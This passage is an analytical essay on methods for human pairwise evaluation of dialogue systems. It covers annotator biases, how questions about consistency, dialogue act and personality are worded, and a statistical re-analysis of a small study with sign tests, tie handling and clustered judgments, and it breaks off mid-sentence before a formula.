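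Other information on the screen can matter more than position. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* also tested how people respond to a claim that most others prefer one system. Their choices followed the claim in 47 percent of judgments, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Irrelevant information about a system had a weaker effect, at 35 percent against the same baseline. Hiding the systems' names and other people's votes avoids both problems.

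### What an A/A test can find

An A/A test compares a system with itself. Li and colleagues ran three such tests, using their best questions about engagingness, interestingness and humanness. All three results were "close to 50-50", with no sign that annotators strongly preferred either side of the screen.

An A/A test, in which both replies come from the same system, can reveal position bias because position is the only consistent difference between the two sides. It can't reveal a bias towards longer replies, lists or a confident tone, because replies with these features are equally likely to appear on either side. Researchers could check how often the longer reply wins, but it might win because it is better.

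A nearly 50-50 split of wins between the two positions doesn't rule out a small position bias. If one position wins 53 percent of the time, researchers would need about 2,200 judgments for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias at the 5 percent significance level.

Opposite position biases can also cancel out when annotators' choices are pooled. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) examined 8,000 judgments by 346 crowdworkers about which of two texts was harder to read, and identified six workers with a position bias. One chose left 19 times and right 3 times, while another chose left 4 times and right 19 times. Together, the six chose left 63 times and right 52 times, which is close enough to even to pass an A/A test. Counting left and right choices separately for each annotator avoids this problem.

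In a single-turn study, an A/A test also needs a system that can give different replies to the same context. Otherwise annotators see two identical texts and may realise that it's a test.

### Length

Annotators can see a reply's length before they read it, and a longer reply may look more thorough. It may also contain more useful information, which makes length bias hard to measure.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to separate length from quality. They used a language model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, then had practising lawyers compare them. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9 percent of the time, but that document was also longer in 99.3 percent of pairs. Twelve of the lawyers then rejudged 300 pairs in which the weaker document had been replaced with a new version, longer than the better one by about as much as the original had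 been shorter.

The share of lawyers' choices that favoured the better document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. Yang and colleagues assumed that length had helped the better document before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards:

before: 50 + quality + length = 70.3

after: 50 + quality − length = 43.7

Solving the equations gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for quality. If both documents had been equally long, the better one would have won 57 percent of comparisons. The 13.3 points may not all be bias, because the new versions may have contained more useful analysis as well as more words. The estimate is also uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 11.3 to 41.1 points.

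In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better document about as often when the length difference was smallest (64.0 percent) as when it was largest (65.7 percent). They may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

Studies of shorter texts have found smaller effects. Crowdworkers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* chose the longer reply 52 percent of the time. In the human preference data from *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Such averages don't show whether the effect is stronger in pairs where one reply is much longer. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated longer replies higher, especially when reading rather than listening.

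In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), quality ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

Researchers can reduce length bias by comparing only replies of similar length. This means discarding pairs, and the remaining ones may not represent how the chatbots usually behave. Another approach is to keep every pair and use logistic regression, which estimates how the probability p that system A wins changes with length:

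log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (length of A's reply − length of B's reply)

Here, b measures the effect of length, and a measures A's advantage when both replies are equally long. If A almost always writes more, few pairs have replies of similar length, so the estimate of a depends heavily on the form of the equation. If A's replies are longer because they answer the question more fully, correcting for length with either method will make A look worse than it is.

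### Formatting and a confident tone

Checking whether a reply is true takes more effort than noticing that it sounds sure of itself. Hosking and colleagues studied this by secretly instructing language models to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out replies that refused to answer, the shares marked as factually wrong were:

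| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive replies, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there, even though they had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers were marking errors, not choosing between replies, but an annotator who doesn't notice an error can't count it against a reply when choosing.

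Asking annotators a narrow question doesn't fully remove bias, because their overall impression of a reply still affects their answers. Hosking and colleagues included some replies that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers marked them as irrelevant, but were also more likely to mark them as factually wrong, although being off topic doesn't make a reply false.

Formatting also affects which reply people choose. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people in human preference datasets favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but not emojis or links. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbot replies, warns that a reply's opening words and how quickly it appears may also influence votes.

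Researchers can remove bold and list formatting and show both replies at the same time. Tone is harder to remove because changing it means rewriting the reply. Statistical adjustments for style, which some public leaderboards use, have the same weakness as adjustments for length. If the question is which reply is more engaging, a lively style may be a good reason to prefer one. If accuracy matters, separate annotators can check the facts before the researchers look at the preferences.

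### Earlier items and earlier questions

When annotators see both replies together, the previous item affects the standard they apply to both. But earlier questions can still change which qualities they notice. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings were more closely related to errors in almost every category when people had first checked for errors than when they hadn't. In a pairwise study, asking about consistency first could similarly make annotators give it more weight when they choose the better reply overall.

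Randomising the order of questions spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it. Giving each question to different annotators removes it but requires more people.

Annotators may also become tired or careless over a long session. Broukhim and colleagues found no change in ratings over 20 items, although people gradually worked faster. This is reassuring for short sessions, but it doesn't show what happens after several hundred items.

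Workers' experience in earlier studies might also affect their judgments. Santhanam and Shaikh found that workers who had evaluated chatbots before were less consistent with one another, and suggested that they brought preconceived ideas. On the six-point scale, reliability for coherence was 0.38 among 15 experienced workers and 0.82 among 25 newcomers. For ranking, it was 0.63 among 13 experienced workers and 0.72 among 27 newcomers. These figures seem to be the reliability of each group's average, which rises with group size. Adjusting for group size removes the newcomers' advantage in ranking but not on the scale. Earlier experience may therefore have affected how workers used the scale more than which replies they preferred.

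### Interest in the topic

People who enjoy a topic may enjoy a conversation about it regardless of what the chatbot does. Papangelis and colleagues' chatbot offered to tell users a story. Those who accepted later rated the whole conversation 3.63 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.00 among those who declined. The story may have improved the conversation, but the people who wanted to hear it were probably also more inclined to like the chatbot.

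In a single-turn comparison, both replies continue the same conversation, so an annotator's interest in its topic can't favour either one. Annotators' interests can still matter if the replies introduce different topics. If one chatbot keeps bringing up football, for example, its win rate will depend on how many annotators like football.

People also want different things from the same answer. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers about how they judge AI models. Correctness was a criterion for 92 percent, clarity for 59 percent, and fit with their own way of working for 41 percent. Using many annotators and varied conversations limits the influence of individual interests but can't remove interests that the whole group shares, so a group of football fans will still favour the football chatbot.

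### Careless clicking

Some annotators don't read the replies. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* examined an image-comparison task in which one worker chose the left image 96 times and another chose it 90 times, and neither ever chose the right. If the order is random, always choosing the same side favours neither system, but it moves the win rate towards 50 percent. Random clicking has the same effect and is harder to spot because it leaves no obvious pattern.

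Control items with a known answer catch some of these annotators. Broukhim and colleagues began with a pair in which one reply was nonsense, and 12 of 106 participants failed to choose the sensible one. Someone clicking at random has about a 50 percent chance of passing, so if all 12 were guessing, roughly 12 other guessers probably passed. Li and colleagues found that one control pair was a reasonable compromise between cost and noise.

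With three control items, about one in eight annotators who guess would pass them all. If careful annotators answer each item correctly 97 percent of the time, about 9 percent of them would still fail at least one.

Requiring a written reason slows careless clicking and gives researchers something to inspect. But an annotator can paste the same sentence every time, and even an honest explanation may leave out the influence of length or tone because the annotator didn't notice it.

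Control items can also miss people who read carefully but have a strong bias. If the correct reply is always longer, someone who prefers long replies will pass every time. To avoid this, researchers can make some of the correct replies shorter and plainer than the wrong ones.

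## What do questions about consistency, dialogue act and personality measure?

Even a careful annotator with no strong bias may understand a question differently from the researcher who wrote it. The annotator's choices then measure a different quality from the one named in the results. Construct validity is the extent to which a question measures the quality it is meant to.

### How Li and colleagues chose the ACUTE-Eval questions

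Li and colleagues tried 13 question wordings: four about interestingness and three each about engagingness, humanness and knowledge. They had about 20 annotators answer each one and measured agreement as the share who gave the more popular answer.

| Quality | Wording with the highest agreement | Wording with the lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | Who the annotator would prefer for a long conversation (87.5%) | Which speaker is more engaging (82.5%) |
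| Interestingness | Which speaker is more interesting, if one is interesting and one boring (86.7%) | Which speaker is more boring (69.6%) |
| Humanness | Which speaker sounds more human (76.9%, tied with "more like a real person") | Which speaker is human, if one is a bot (71.4%) |
| Knowledge | Which speaker is more knowledgeable, if the other is more ignorant (100%) | Which speaker is more well-informed (85.0%) |

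Interestingness had the widest gap, at 17 points. The lowest figure comes from a reversed question, where annotators had to pick the worse speaker, and some may have picked the better one by mistake.

However, a gap this large could easily be due to chance. If all four wordings had a true agreement of 77 percent and 20 judgments each, the highest and lowest results would still differ by about 19 points on average. Wording may well matter, but this experiment is too small to show which wording is best.

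The test was also very easy. For each of the two chat tasks, Li and colleagues hand-picked a single pair of conversations, one between two people and the other between a person and a weak chatbot that repeated itself. Annotators could choose the human by noticing the repetition, without thinking about interest or knowledge. The question "Which speaker repeats itself less?" might also have reached nearly 100 percent agreement, but it would be a poor measure of knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that high agreement makes it more likely that annotators all understand a question in the same way, but doesn't guarantee that they understand it as intended.

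Comparing systems that ought to differ in the quality is a better check than perfect agreement on one easy pair. Li and colleagues' main results include such a comparison, because only some of their chatbots could look up facts in Wikipedia. Among chatbots that write their own replies, the one with access to Wikipedia won 79 percent of comparisons on knowledge and 67 percent on engagingness. This suggests that annotators did respond to knowledge. But among chatbots that pick ready-made replies, the one with access won only 49 percent on knowledge. Perhaps looking things up made little difference to that chatbot's replies, or perhaps annotators couldn't tell the difference.

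None of the 13 wordings is about consistency, dialogue acts or personas, so researchers who study these qualities have to find their own. Others have reused ACUTE-Eval questions in a new setting. In *Partner Personas Generation for Diverse Dialogue Generation* (Lu, Lam and colleagues, 2021), three annotators compared single replies in 70 contexts. One question was whom they would prefer for a long conversation. The new system won between 69 and 80 percent of comparisons on all four qualities. It may have been better on each quality, or the annotators may have answered every question according to which reply they preferred overall.

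Liu and colleagues asked these three questions about single replies, and report no test of the wordings:

| Quality | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | "Which response do you think is more consistent to the above conversation context?" |
| Dialogue act | "Which response do you think is more related to the given dialog act (intention)?" |
| Personality | "Which response do you think is more related to the personality?" |

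### Three meanings of consistency

"Consistent" can mean that a reply fits the last message or that it contradicts nothing earlier in the conversation. It can also mean that the facts and opinions a speaker states stay the same over many turns, which a single reply can't show.

A chatbot's reply can be consistent with the user's last message but contradict what the chatbot said earlier. *Addressing Inquiries about History* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a conversation in which a chatbot called Plato says it has no dog but would love one. The user then mentions having three dogs, and Plato answers, "I have three dogs too."

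An invented pair shows how this can divide annotators:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | A user says she has just moved to Lisbon and knows nobody there. Her partner says he has lived in the same village all his life. She asks whether he ever gets bored. |
| Reply A | "Never! I was much more bored when I lived in Paris." |
| Reply B | "You could join a running club in Lisbon." |

Annotators can choose different replies because they define consistency differently. For example, reply A might answer the question but contradict the speaker's earlier statement, while reply B contradicts nothing but doesn't answer the question. An annotator who thinks consistency means fitting the last message will choose A, and one who thinks it means avoiding contradictions will choose B. Each is right by their own definition, but their answers count as a disagreement, although they may both see the same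 fault in each reply.

Finch and colleagues avoid this problem in ABC-Eval, a method in which annotators read a conversation and mark whether each chatbot message shows a particular behaviour. It has separate labels for several things that people might call inconsistency. Applied to the invented pair, they give:

| Label | Meaning | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts something the same speaker said earlier | Yes | No |
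| Partner contradiction | Contradicts or misremembers something the other person said | No | No |
| Ignore | Ignores what the other person just said | No | Yes |
| Irrelevant | Interrupts the topic with unrelated information | No | No |

Two annotators independently labelled 100 of Finch and colleagues' conversations. They agreed more on most of these yes-or-no labels than on most ratings or whole-dialogue comparisons. Training may explain part of the higher agreement. Before labelling, annotators practised on three conversations and had their mistakes explained, and only those who did well on the last one could continue.

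Giving annotators fewer labels at a time may also have improved agreement. In an early trial, each task had four to nine labels, and agreement among graduate students was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.50 when each task had at most four related labels, although the conversations had also changed.

Labels also show how rare contradictions can be. Finch and colleagues found contradictions and needless repetition in about 5 percent of the chatbots' replies. Suppose two chatbots each contradict the conversation in 5 percent of their replies, independently of each other. The chance that neither reply in a pair has a contradiction is then:

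0.95 × 0.95 = 90%

Only 9.5 percent of pairs would have a contradiction in exactly one reply, so if annotators judged only contradictions, about nine in ten comparisons would be ties.

In Liu and colleagues' study, annotators picked a winner in slightly more than half of the consistency judgments. Unless the chatbots contradicted themselves very often, the annotators must also have considered other things, such as how well a reply fitted the last message. Liu and colleagues also limited the contexts to four sentences in one dataset and three in the other, which left little to contradict.

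*PersonalityChat* (Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results. Annotators compared single replies from two chatbots in 200 contexts, with separate questions about coherence and consistency. For a pair of small models, 64 percent of the consistency judgments were ties, compared with 38 percent for coherence and 16 percent for overall quality. For a pair of larger models, the figures were 76, 40 and 13 percent. When annotators could credit a reply for coherence separately, they usually judged the two replies equally consistent.

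Researchers can get more decisive comparisons by choosing contexts where a contradiction is likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues let two chatbots talk to each other while a program inserted questions about what one of them had said. If that chatbot had said it would love to visit New York next year, for example, the program might ask where it would like to go. A judge then compared only the answer and the earlier statement and decided whether they were consistent.

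An automatic detector flagged about 25 percent of Plato's answers as contradictions and 43 percent of the answers from another chatbot, Blender. These rates aren't directly comparable with Finch and colleagues' 5 percent, because the chatbots were different and the detector makes mistakes. Still, they suggest that asking about earlier statements exposes many contradictions that ordinary conversation would not.

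People seem to agree about a chatbot's consistency when they deliberately ask it about things it has already said. Li, Zhang and colleagues had three experts from their own laboratory chat with four chatbots in this way. All three ranked the chatbots in the same order, though their scores for Blender ranged from 0.31 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single-turn study could use contexts that end with such a question. It would also need to check whether the replies answer the question, because a chatbot that always says "I'm not sure" would never contradict itself.

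### Dialogue acts are usually present or absent

A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation. Liu and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations in which every sentence has one of four labels. The examples here are invented:

| Act | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives information | "The train leaves at six." |
| Question | Asks for information | "When does the train leave?" |
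| Directive | Tries to get the other person to do something | "Take the earlier train." |
| Commissive | Commits to doing something | "I'll meet you at the station." |

Liu and colleagues told their chatbot which dialogue act to perform, and annotators chose the reply "more related" to that act. A reply usually either performs an act or doesn't, but one that doesn't can still be related to it. For example, "I was about to ask you that" is related to asking but isn't a question.

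Some replies are hard to classify even with a clearer question. "Could you close the window?" is a request phrased as a question. "I'm busy tonight. Are you free tomorrow?" both gives information and asks a question. Liu and colleagues also trained a program to predict the act from a sentence, and it matched the dataset's labels 83 percent of the time. Some of the errors may come from ambiguous sentences like these rather than from flaws in the program.

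The program's results give a rough idea of how often a comparison has a clear winner. By its count, Liu and colleagues' main system performed the requested act in 78.6 percent of replies, and an older method called soft prompt-tuning did so in 70.5 percent. If the two systems succeed independently, pairs of replies would divide as follows:

| | Older method performs the act | Older method doesn't |
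|---|---|---|
| Main system performs the act | 55.4% | 23.2% |
| Main system doesn't | 15.1% | 6.3% |

In only 38 percent of pairs does exactly one reply perform the act. In another 55 percent, both replies do, so a careful annotator should choose a tie. An annotator who prefers to name a winner may pick the more natural or interesting reply, though neither quality is related to the act.

In the remaining 6 percent, neither reply performs the requested act, but one can still win. Suppose the act is a question and the replies are "I like tea" and "Tell me about your favourite tea." The second is a directive, but it seeks information, so annotators may well find it more related to asking and give the system credit for a reply that failed.

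Liu and colleagues' annotators answered "neutral" in 49 to 59 percent of their dialogue act judgments, depending on the comparison. The same calculation predicts 61 to 64 percent, so ties of this kind could explain most of the neutral answers. But a neutral answer doesn't show whether both replies succeeded or both failed.

Yes-or-no labels on each reply would show this, and they would also show which system is ahead. Each system's success rate includes the pairs in which both succeed, so these cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

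A's success rate − B's success rate = share where only A succeeds − share where only B succeeds

In the example, 78.6 − 70.5 and 23.2 − 15.1 both give a lead of 8.1 points. If annotators judged only the act, choosing between replies would give the same lead as labelling each reply, but it would not show the two success rates.

A high success rate doesn't prove that a chatbot follows instructions, because the context already makes some acts likely. For example, people usually answer a question by giving information. DialoGPT, the model Liu and colleagues built their system on, performed the right act in 58 percent of cases without extra training. A harder test would request an act that the context doesn't suggest, such as answering a question with another question.

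Annotators should judge a reply's quality separately from its dialogue act, because "Why?" is always a question but often a poor reply.

### A user's persona is not a chatbot's personality

For their question about personality, Liu and colleagues used FoCus, a dataset of conversations in which a chatbot answers questions about landmarks. Each conversation comes with persona sentences, which are facts and preferences such as an interest in old ships. Personality, by contrast, is a lasting pattern of behaviour, such as being outgoing or anxious. Liu and colleagues call the same measure "personality" in the question and "persona" in the results table.

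The persona in FoCus also describes the user, not the chatbot. Lu and colleagues distinguish a self persona, which describes the chatbot, from a partner persona, which describes the user. A chatbot given a self persona should stay in character, and one given a partner persona should adapt its answers to the user. Liu and colleagues don't specify in their question whose personality they mean.

This can lead annotators to reward a mistake. Suppose a user who likes old ships asks what to see in a harbour town. One chatbot replies, "I love old ships too!", while another recommends the maritime museum. Both replies relate to the persona, and the first may seem more closely related, but only the second uses it to help the user. *In Dialogues We Learn* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the paper's own chatbot sometimes took on the other speaker's persona, an error called inversion. It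 also sometimes contradicted its persona or invented details.

Some questions don't need the persona. A user who asks when a castle opens probably wants the opening hours, whatever their hobbies. FoCus includes labels that show which persona sentences people actually used, and Liu and colleagues' automatic measure considered only those sentences. Showing annotators only those sentences would make their task clearer too. The automatic measure can't detect inversion because it compares the words in a reply with those in the persona, and "I love old ships too!" shares many words with the persona.

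Personas usually contain little information about personality. Lotfi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to guess personality traits from the personas in PersonaChat. They used the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, ChatGPT could answer "probably high", "probably low" or "no clues", and "no clues" was the most common answer for four of the five.

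Two human annotators who did the same for 100 personas also guessed at only 2.35 of the five traits on average. Their answers differed from ChatGPT's on 1.88 traits per persona, but the guesses were rarely opposite, so most differences were about whether the facts revealed the trait at all.

### Testing personality with opposite traits

To test whether a chatbot could express a personality trait, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 pairs of conversations for each trait. The conversations in a pair had the same personas but opposite instructions, such as high and low extraversion. Two annotators chose the conversation in which the chatbot showed more of the trait. One was a psychology student, and the other received an explanation of the Big Five.

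| Trait | "High" version chosen | Tie | "Low" version chosen | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 66% | 18% | 16% | 0.56 |
| Conscientiousness | 36% | 40% | 24% | 0.29 |
| Extraversion | 64% | 20% | 16% | 0.46 |
| Agreeableness | 72% | 14% | 14% | 0.49 |
| Neuroticism | 42% | 46% | 14% | 0.25 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Each pair has an intended answer, so the researchers could check whether annotators chose it, which they couldn't do with a question about relatedness.

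For openness, extraversion and agreeableness, annotators usually chose the intended conversation. This is evidence that the question measures those traits. The results for conscientiousness and neuroticism are harder to interpret. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot didn't express these two traits clearly enough, but the annotators may also have had different ideas of how they appear in conversation. The annotators read whole dialogues, so agreement might be lower for single replies.

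Newer work suggests that people can judge traits from one reply if the chatbot expresses them strongly. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) control a language model's personality by changing its internal activations while it writes, a technique called steering. They define both ends of each Big Five trait. For extraversion, the high end is being talkative and seeking company, and the low end is being reserved and preferring to be alone.

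Three experts rated 200 steered replies from 1 to 5 without knowing the steering strength. Their average ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of a language model given the same instructions. The replies came from four steering strengths, including one that suppressed the trait, so many of the differences were probably easy to see. The correlation for each trait is based on only 20 replies.

Feng and colleagues also used PersonalityBench, a 2025 test by other researchers with about 90 questions per trait on how to act in a situation. They had a language model score each answer from 1 to 5 for one trait, with a list of factors to consider. Here too, the judge is told which trait to look for.

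In a separate test, Feng and colleagues used a language model to compare steered and ordinary replies in pairs. It judged them on trait adherence, role consistency, authenticity and information fidelity. Steered replies from Qwen3-4B had win rates of 92.2 percent on trait adherence, 90.6 percent on role consistency and 92.4 percent on authenticity. For Ministral-8B, the figures were 74.3, 73.2 and 74.2 percent. Within each of the six models tested, these three win rates differed by at most 4.2 percentage points, while win rates for information fidelity were much lower.

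Steering may have improved all three qualities by the same amount, or the judge may not have distinguished between them. Trait adherence is also harder to interpret because its definition covers emotional states as well as traits. In one scenario, a food truck owner should sound overwhelmed because of a long queue, but that is a passing mood that a usually calm person could also have.

### Better wordings

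Researchers can choose the question that matches the quality they want to measure. Some of these wordings follow definitions that others have tested, but the exact sentences are new unless marked otherwise in the last column.

| Quality | Suggested question | Answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the last message | Does the reply ignore what the other person just said? | Yes or no for each reply | Based on an ABC-Eval label |
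| Contradiction | Does the reply contradict anything this speaker said earlier? Anything the other person said? | Yes or no for each reply | Based on two ABC-Eval labels |
| Dialogue act | Does the reply ask a question? (Or make a request, and so on) | Yes or no for each reply | No direct test |
| User's persona | Which reply makes better use of these facts about the user? | A, B, both equally, or neither | No direct test |
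| Chatbot's persona | Which reply reflects the speaker's persona more accurately and consistently? | A, B or tie | Close to the criterion that Cheng and colleagues used; kappa 0.53 |
| Personality trait | Which reply sounds more outgoing? (With a definition) | A, B or tie | Similar question tested on whole dialogues by Lotfi and colleagues; kappa 0.46 for extraversion |

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on single replies. Five annotators compared replies from two systems in 500 contexts, judging persona, style and fluency separately. Style meant wording and tone, which are closer to personality than a list of facts is. Agreement on style was 0.56, slightly higher than on persona. But the systems differed a lot, with one winning 68.8 percent of the persona comparisons, so agreement might be lower for more similar systems.

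Before the main study, researchers can test a question on pairs of replies that differ only in the quality they want to measure. Cheng and colleagues created such replies to train their chatbot, for instance by changing "farmer" to "spaceman" in a sentence about the speaker's job. If the speaker is a farmer, annotators should prefer the original when judging contradictions. Both versions give information, so they should get the same dialogue act label. If annotators also rate the altered reply lower on dialogue act, their general impression is probably influencing their answers. A few dozen different pairs, some of them difficult, would be a stronger test than one obvious pair.

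Yes-or-no labels are better when a quality is either present or absent, especially if both replies often succeed or both often fail. As with scores, the same annotator should label both replies in a pair. Labels take more work than choices when comparing two chatbots, because 100 contexts need 200 labels but only 100 choices. With six chatbots, the same contexts need 600 labels, while comparing every pair takes 1,500 choices.

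Pairwise choices are more useful for qualities that vary by degree. Two replies can both sound outgoing, and a yes-or-no label would hide that one sounds much more outgoing than the other.

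## How much evidence does a small study of this kind give?

Even with a well-worded question, a system may win only because the few conversations in the study happened to suit it. The study by Liu and colleagues is a useful example because they published enough detail to check how much of the result could be due to chance. The chatbots they compared are far weaker than current ones, but the same arithmetic applies to any two systems.

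### How Liu and colleagues compared their systems

Liu and colleagues wanted to control what a chatbot says without retraining it. They left the language model DialoGPT unchanged and trained a small extra module, only a few percent of its size. The module takes an instruction, which is either a dialogue act or a user's persona, and turns it into additional input for the model. In their main system, this input changes with the instruction and enters at every layer of the model. Each of the three rival systems lacks at least one of these features:

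| System | Extra input changes with the instruction | Extra input enters at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Main system | Yes | Yes |
| Prefix-tuning | No | Yes |
| Shallow version of the main system | Yes | No |
| Soft prompt-tuning | No | No |

The comparison with prefix-tuning matters most because those two systems differ mainly in the paper's new idea, adapting the extra input to each instruction.

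Liu and colleagues compared the main system with three rivals on two datasets, DailyDialog and FoCus, which made six comparison groups. They sampled 15 conversations for each group, with some overlap between groups. Annotators answered two questions about each pair of replies, one about consistency and one about the dialogue act or personality. They gave 900 judgments in total.

No group included full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method is comparable to fine-tuning, but they compared the two only on automatic measures.

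### From percentages to counts

Liu and colleagues report percentages but not counts, so the counts below are inferences. Six groups with two questions each give 12 results. If the 900 judgments were divided equally, each result is based on 75 judgments, or five for each of the 15 conversations.

The published percentages fit 75 judgments per result well. On DailyDialog, for example, the main system won 30.7 percent of the dialogue act judgments against soft prompt-tuning, lost 20.0 percent and tied 49.3 percent, which matches 23, 15 and 37 judgments out of 75. All 36 published percentages match whole numbers out of 75. They would also match 150 judgments per result, but only if all 36 counts were even.

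Liu and colleagues don't say how many annotators took part. The five judgments may have come from the same five people each time, or a larger group may have shared the work.

### Testing each result

The sign test is the binomial test from ACUTE-Eval with ties left out, so it treats each remaining judgment as a fair coin toss. With 23 wins and 15 losses, there are 38 tosses:

p = 2 × (probability of at least 23 heads in 38 tosses) = 0.26

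The probability is doubled because a lead of the same size for the other system would be equally surprising. Two equally good systems would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05.

The same test gives these values for all 12 results:

| Dataset and question | Rival | Wins | Losses | Ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
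| DailyDialog, dialogue act | Soft prompt-tuning | 23 | 15 | 37 | 0.26 |
| DailyDialog, dialogue act | Prefix-tuning | 19 | 12 | 44 | 0.28 |
| DailyDialog, dialogue act | Shallow version | 26 | 7 | 42 | 0.001 |
| DailyDialog, consistency | Soft prompt-tuning | 24 | 15 | 36 | 0.20 |
| DailyDialog, consistency | Prefix-tuning | 28 | 12 | 35 | 0.017 |
| DailyDialog, consistency | Shallow version | 29 | 19 | 27 | 0.19 |
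| FoCus, personality | Soft prompt-tuning | 31 | 4 | 40 | 0.000003 |
| FoCus, personality | Prefix-tuning | 17 | 20 | 38 | 0.74 |
| FoCus, personality | Shallow version | 22 | 16 | 37 | 0.42 |
| FoCus, consistency | Soft prompt-tuning | 33 | 10 | 32 | 0.0006 |
| FoCus, consistency | Prefix-tuning | 21 | 6 | 48 | 0.006 |
| FoCus, consistency | Shallow version | 31 | 7 | 37 | 0.0001 |

Six of the 12 results are statistically significant, but only two of these are from DailyDialog, where Liu and colleagues describe a "significantly higher winning rate" than the other prompting methods on both questions. They report no significance test and may have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense. On DailyDialog, the main system's lead was statistically significant only over the shallow version on dialogue acts and over prefix-tuning on consistency.

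The DailyDialog results are stronger when combined, because the main system was ahead in all six comparisons. Against the three rivals together, it won 68 judgments and lost 34 on dialogue acts, and won 81 and lost 46 on consistency. This is reasonable evidence that it was better than the rivals on average, but not that it was better than each one.

The evidence for the new idea itself is mixed. Against prefix-tuning, the main system did well on consistency in both datasets. On questions about following the instruction, it led by 19 to 12 on DailyDialog and trailed by 17 to 20 on FoCus, and neither difference is significant. The 17 wins in 37 on FoCus are compatible with a true win rate of about 31 to 62 percent, so they don't show that the two systems are equally good at using a persona.

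Automatic measures can help here because they cover many more replies. On 5,453 DailyDialog test samples, the program that predicts dialogue acts found the requested act in 75.0 percent of prefix-tuning's replies, compared with 78.6 percent of the main system's. The choice of test samples is unlikely to explain this gap, though the program makes mistakes. On FoCus, prefix-tuning's replies were slightly closer to the persona than the main system's, with 66.9 percent similarity compared with 66.3 percent. Both differences are in the same direction as the human judgments.

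### What to do with ties

Annotators chose "neutral" in 453 of the 900 judgments. With so many ties, the win rate depends heavily on how researchers count them:

| Result for the main system | Ties counted in the total | Ties split equally | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, dialogue act, against soft prompt-tuning | 30.7% | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| FoCus, personality, against soft prompt-tuning | 41.3% | 68.0% | 88.6% |
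| FoCus, consistency, against prefix-tuning | 28.0% | 60.0% | 77.8% |
| All 900 judgments | 33.8% | 58.9% | 68.0% |

The main system never wins more than 44 percent of judgments when ties count in the total, even where it is far ahead. Leaving ties out makes the lead clear but hides how often annotators saw no difference. For example, against prefix-tuning on FoCus consistency, the main system won 78 percent of the judgments that had a winner, but 64 percent of all judgments were ties.

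In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) calculate two win rates, one with ties in the total and one without. Reporting the numbers of wins, losses and ties is simpler and lets readers calculate either rate.

Splitting ties equally is a reasonable way to describe a result, but it can make a significance test misleading. The 21 wins, 6 losses and 48 ties would become 45 wins and 30 losses. Treating these as 75 coin tosses gives a p-value of about 0.1 instead of 0.006. This is a mistake because it treats the ties as random outcomes, when the researcher has divided them exactly in half.

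A tie may reflect the user's request rather than two equally good systems. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed chatbots. About 30 to 40 percent of the votes in their three datasets were ties. Ties were 1.37 times as likely when the request was very easy, and 1.35 times as likely when it was highly objective. The gap between the two chatbots' overall ratings made almost no difference to the likelihood of a tie.

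Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a closer link in other votes from the same website. The median share of ties was 11.4 percent across pairs of chatbots with at least 200 untied votes, but 21.1 percent among the most evenly matched pairs. The two findings may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the request matters a great deal, while Lee averaged over many requests for each pair of chatbots.

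In the study by Liu and colleagues, the share of ties does not reliably show how close two systems are. The result with the most ties has a clear leader, at 21 to 6, while the result with the fewest ties is closer, at 29 to 19.

### Why five judgments of one conversation are not five independent facts

The sign test assumes independent judgments, but five people judging the same two replies are all reacting to the same text. If a rival system produces one nonsensical reply, the main system may get five wins from it. Four such replies among the 15 conversations would give it 20 wins, more than its lead of 19 over the shallow version on dialogue acts.

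Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster, and measure the similarity within clusters with the intraclass correlation, r. It is 0 if judgments of the same conversation are no more alike than judgments of different ones, and 1 if they are always identical. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to studies that assign whole classes of students to a treatment, gives the standard formula for how much larger a sample needs to be when it consists of clusters of m observations. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls this factor the design effect:

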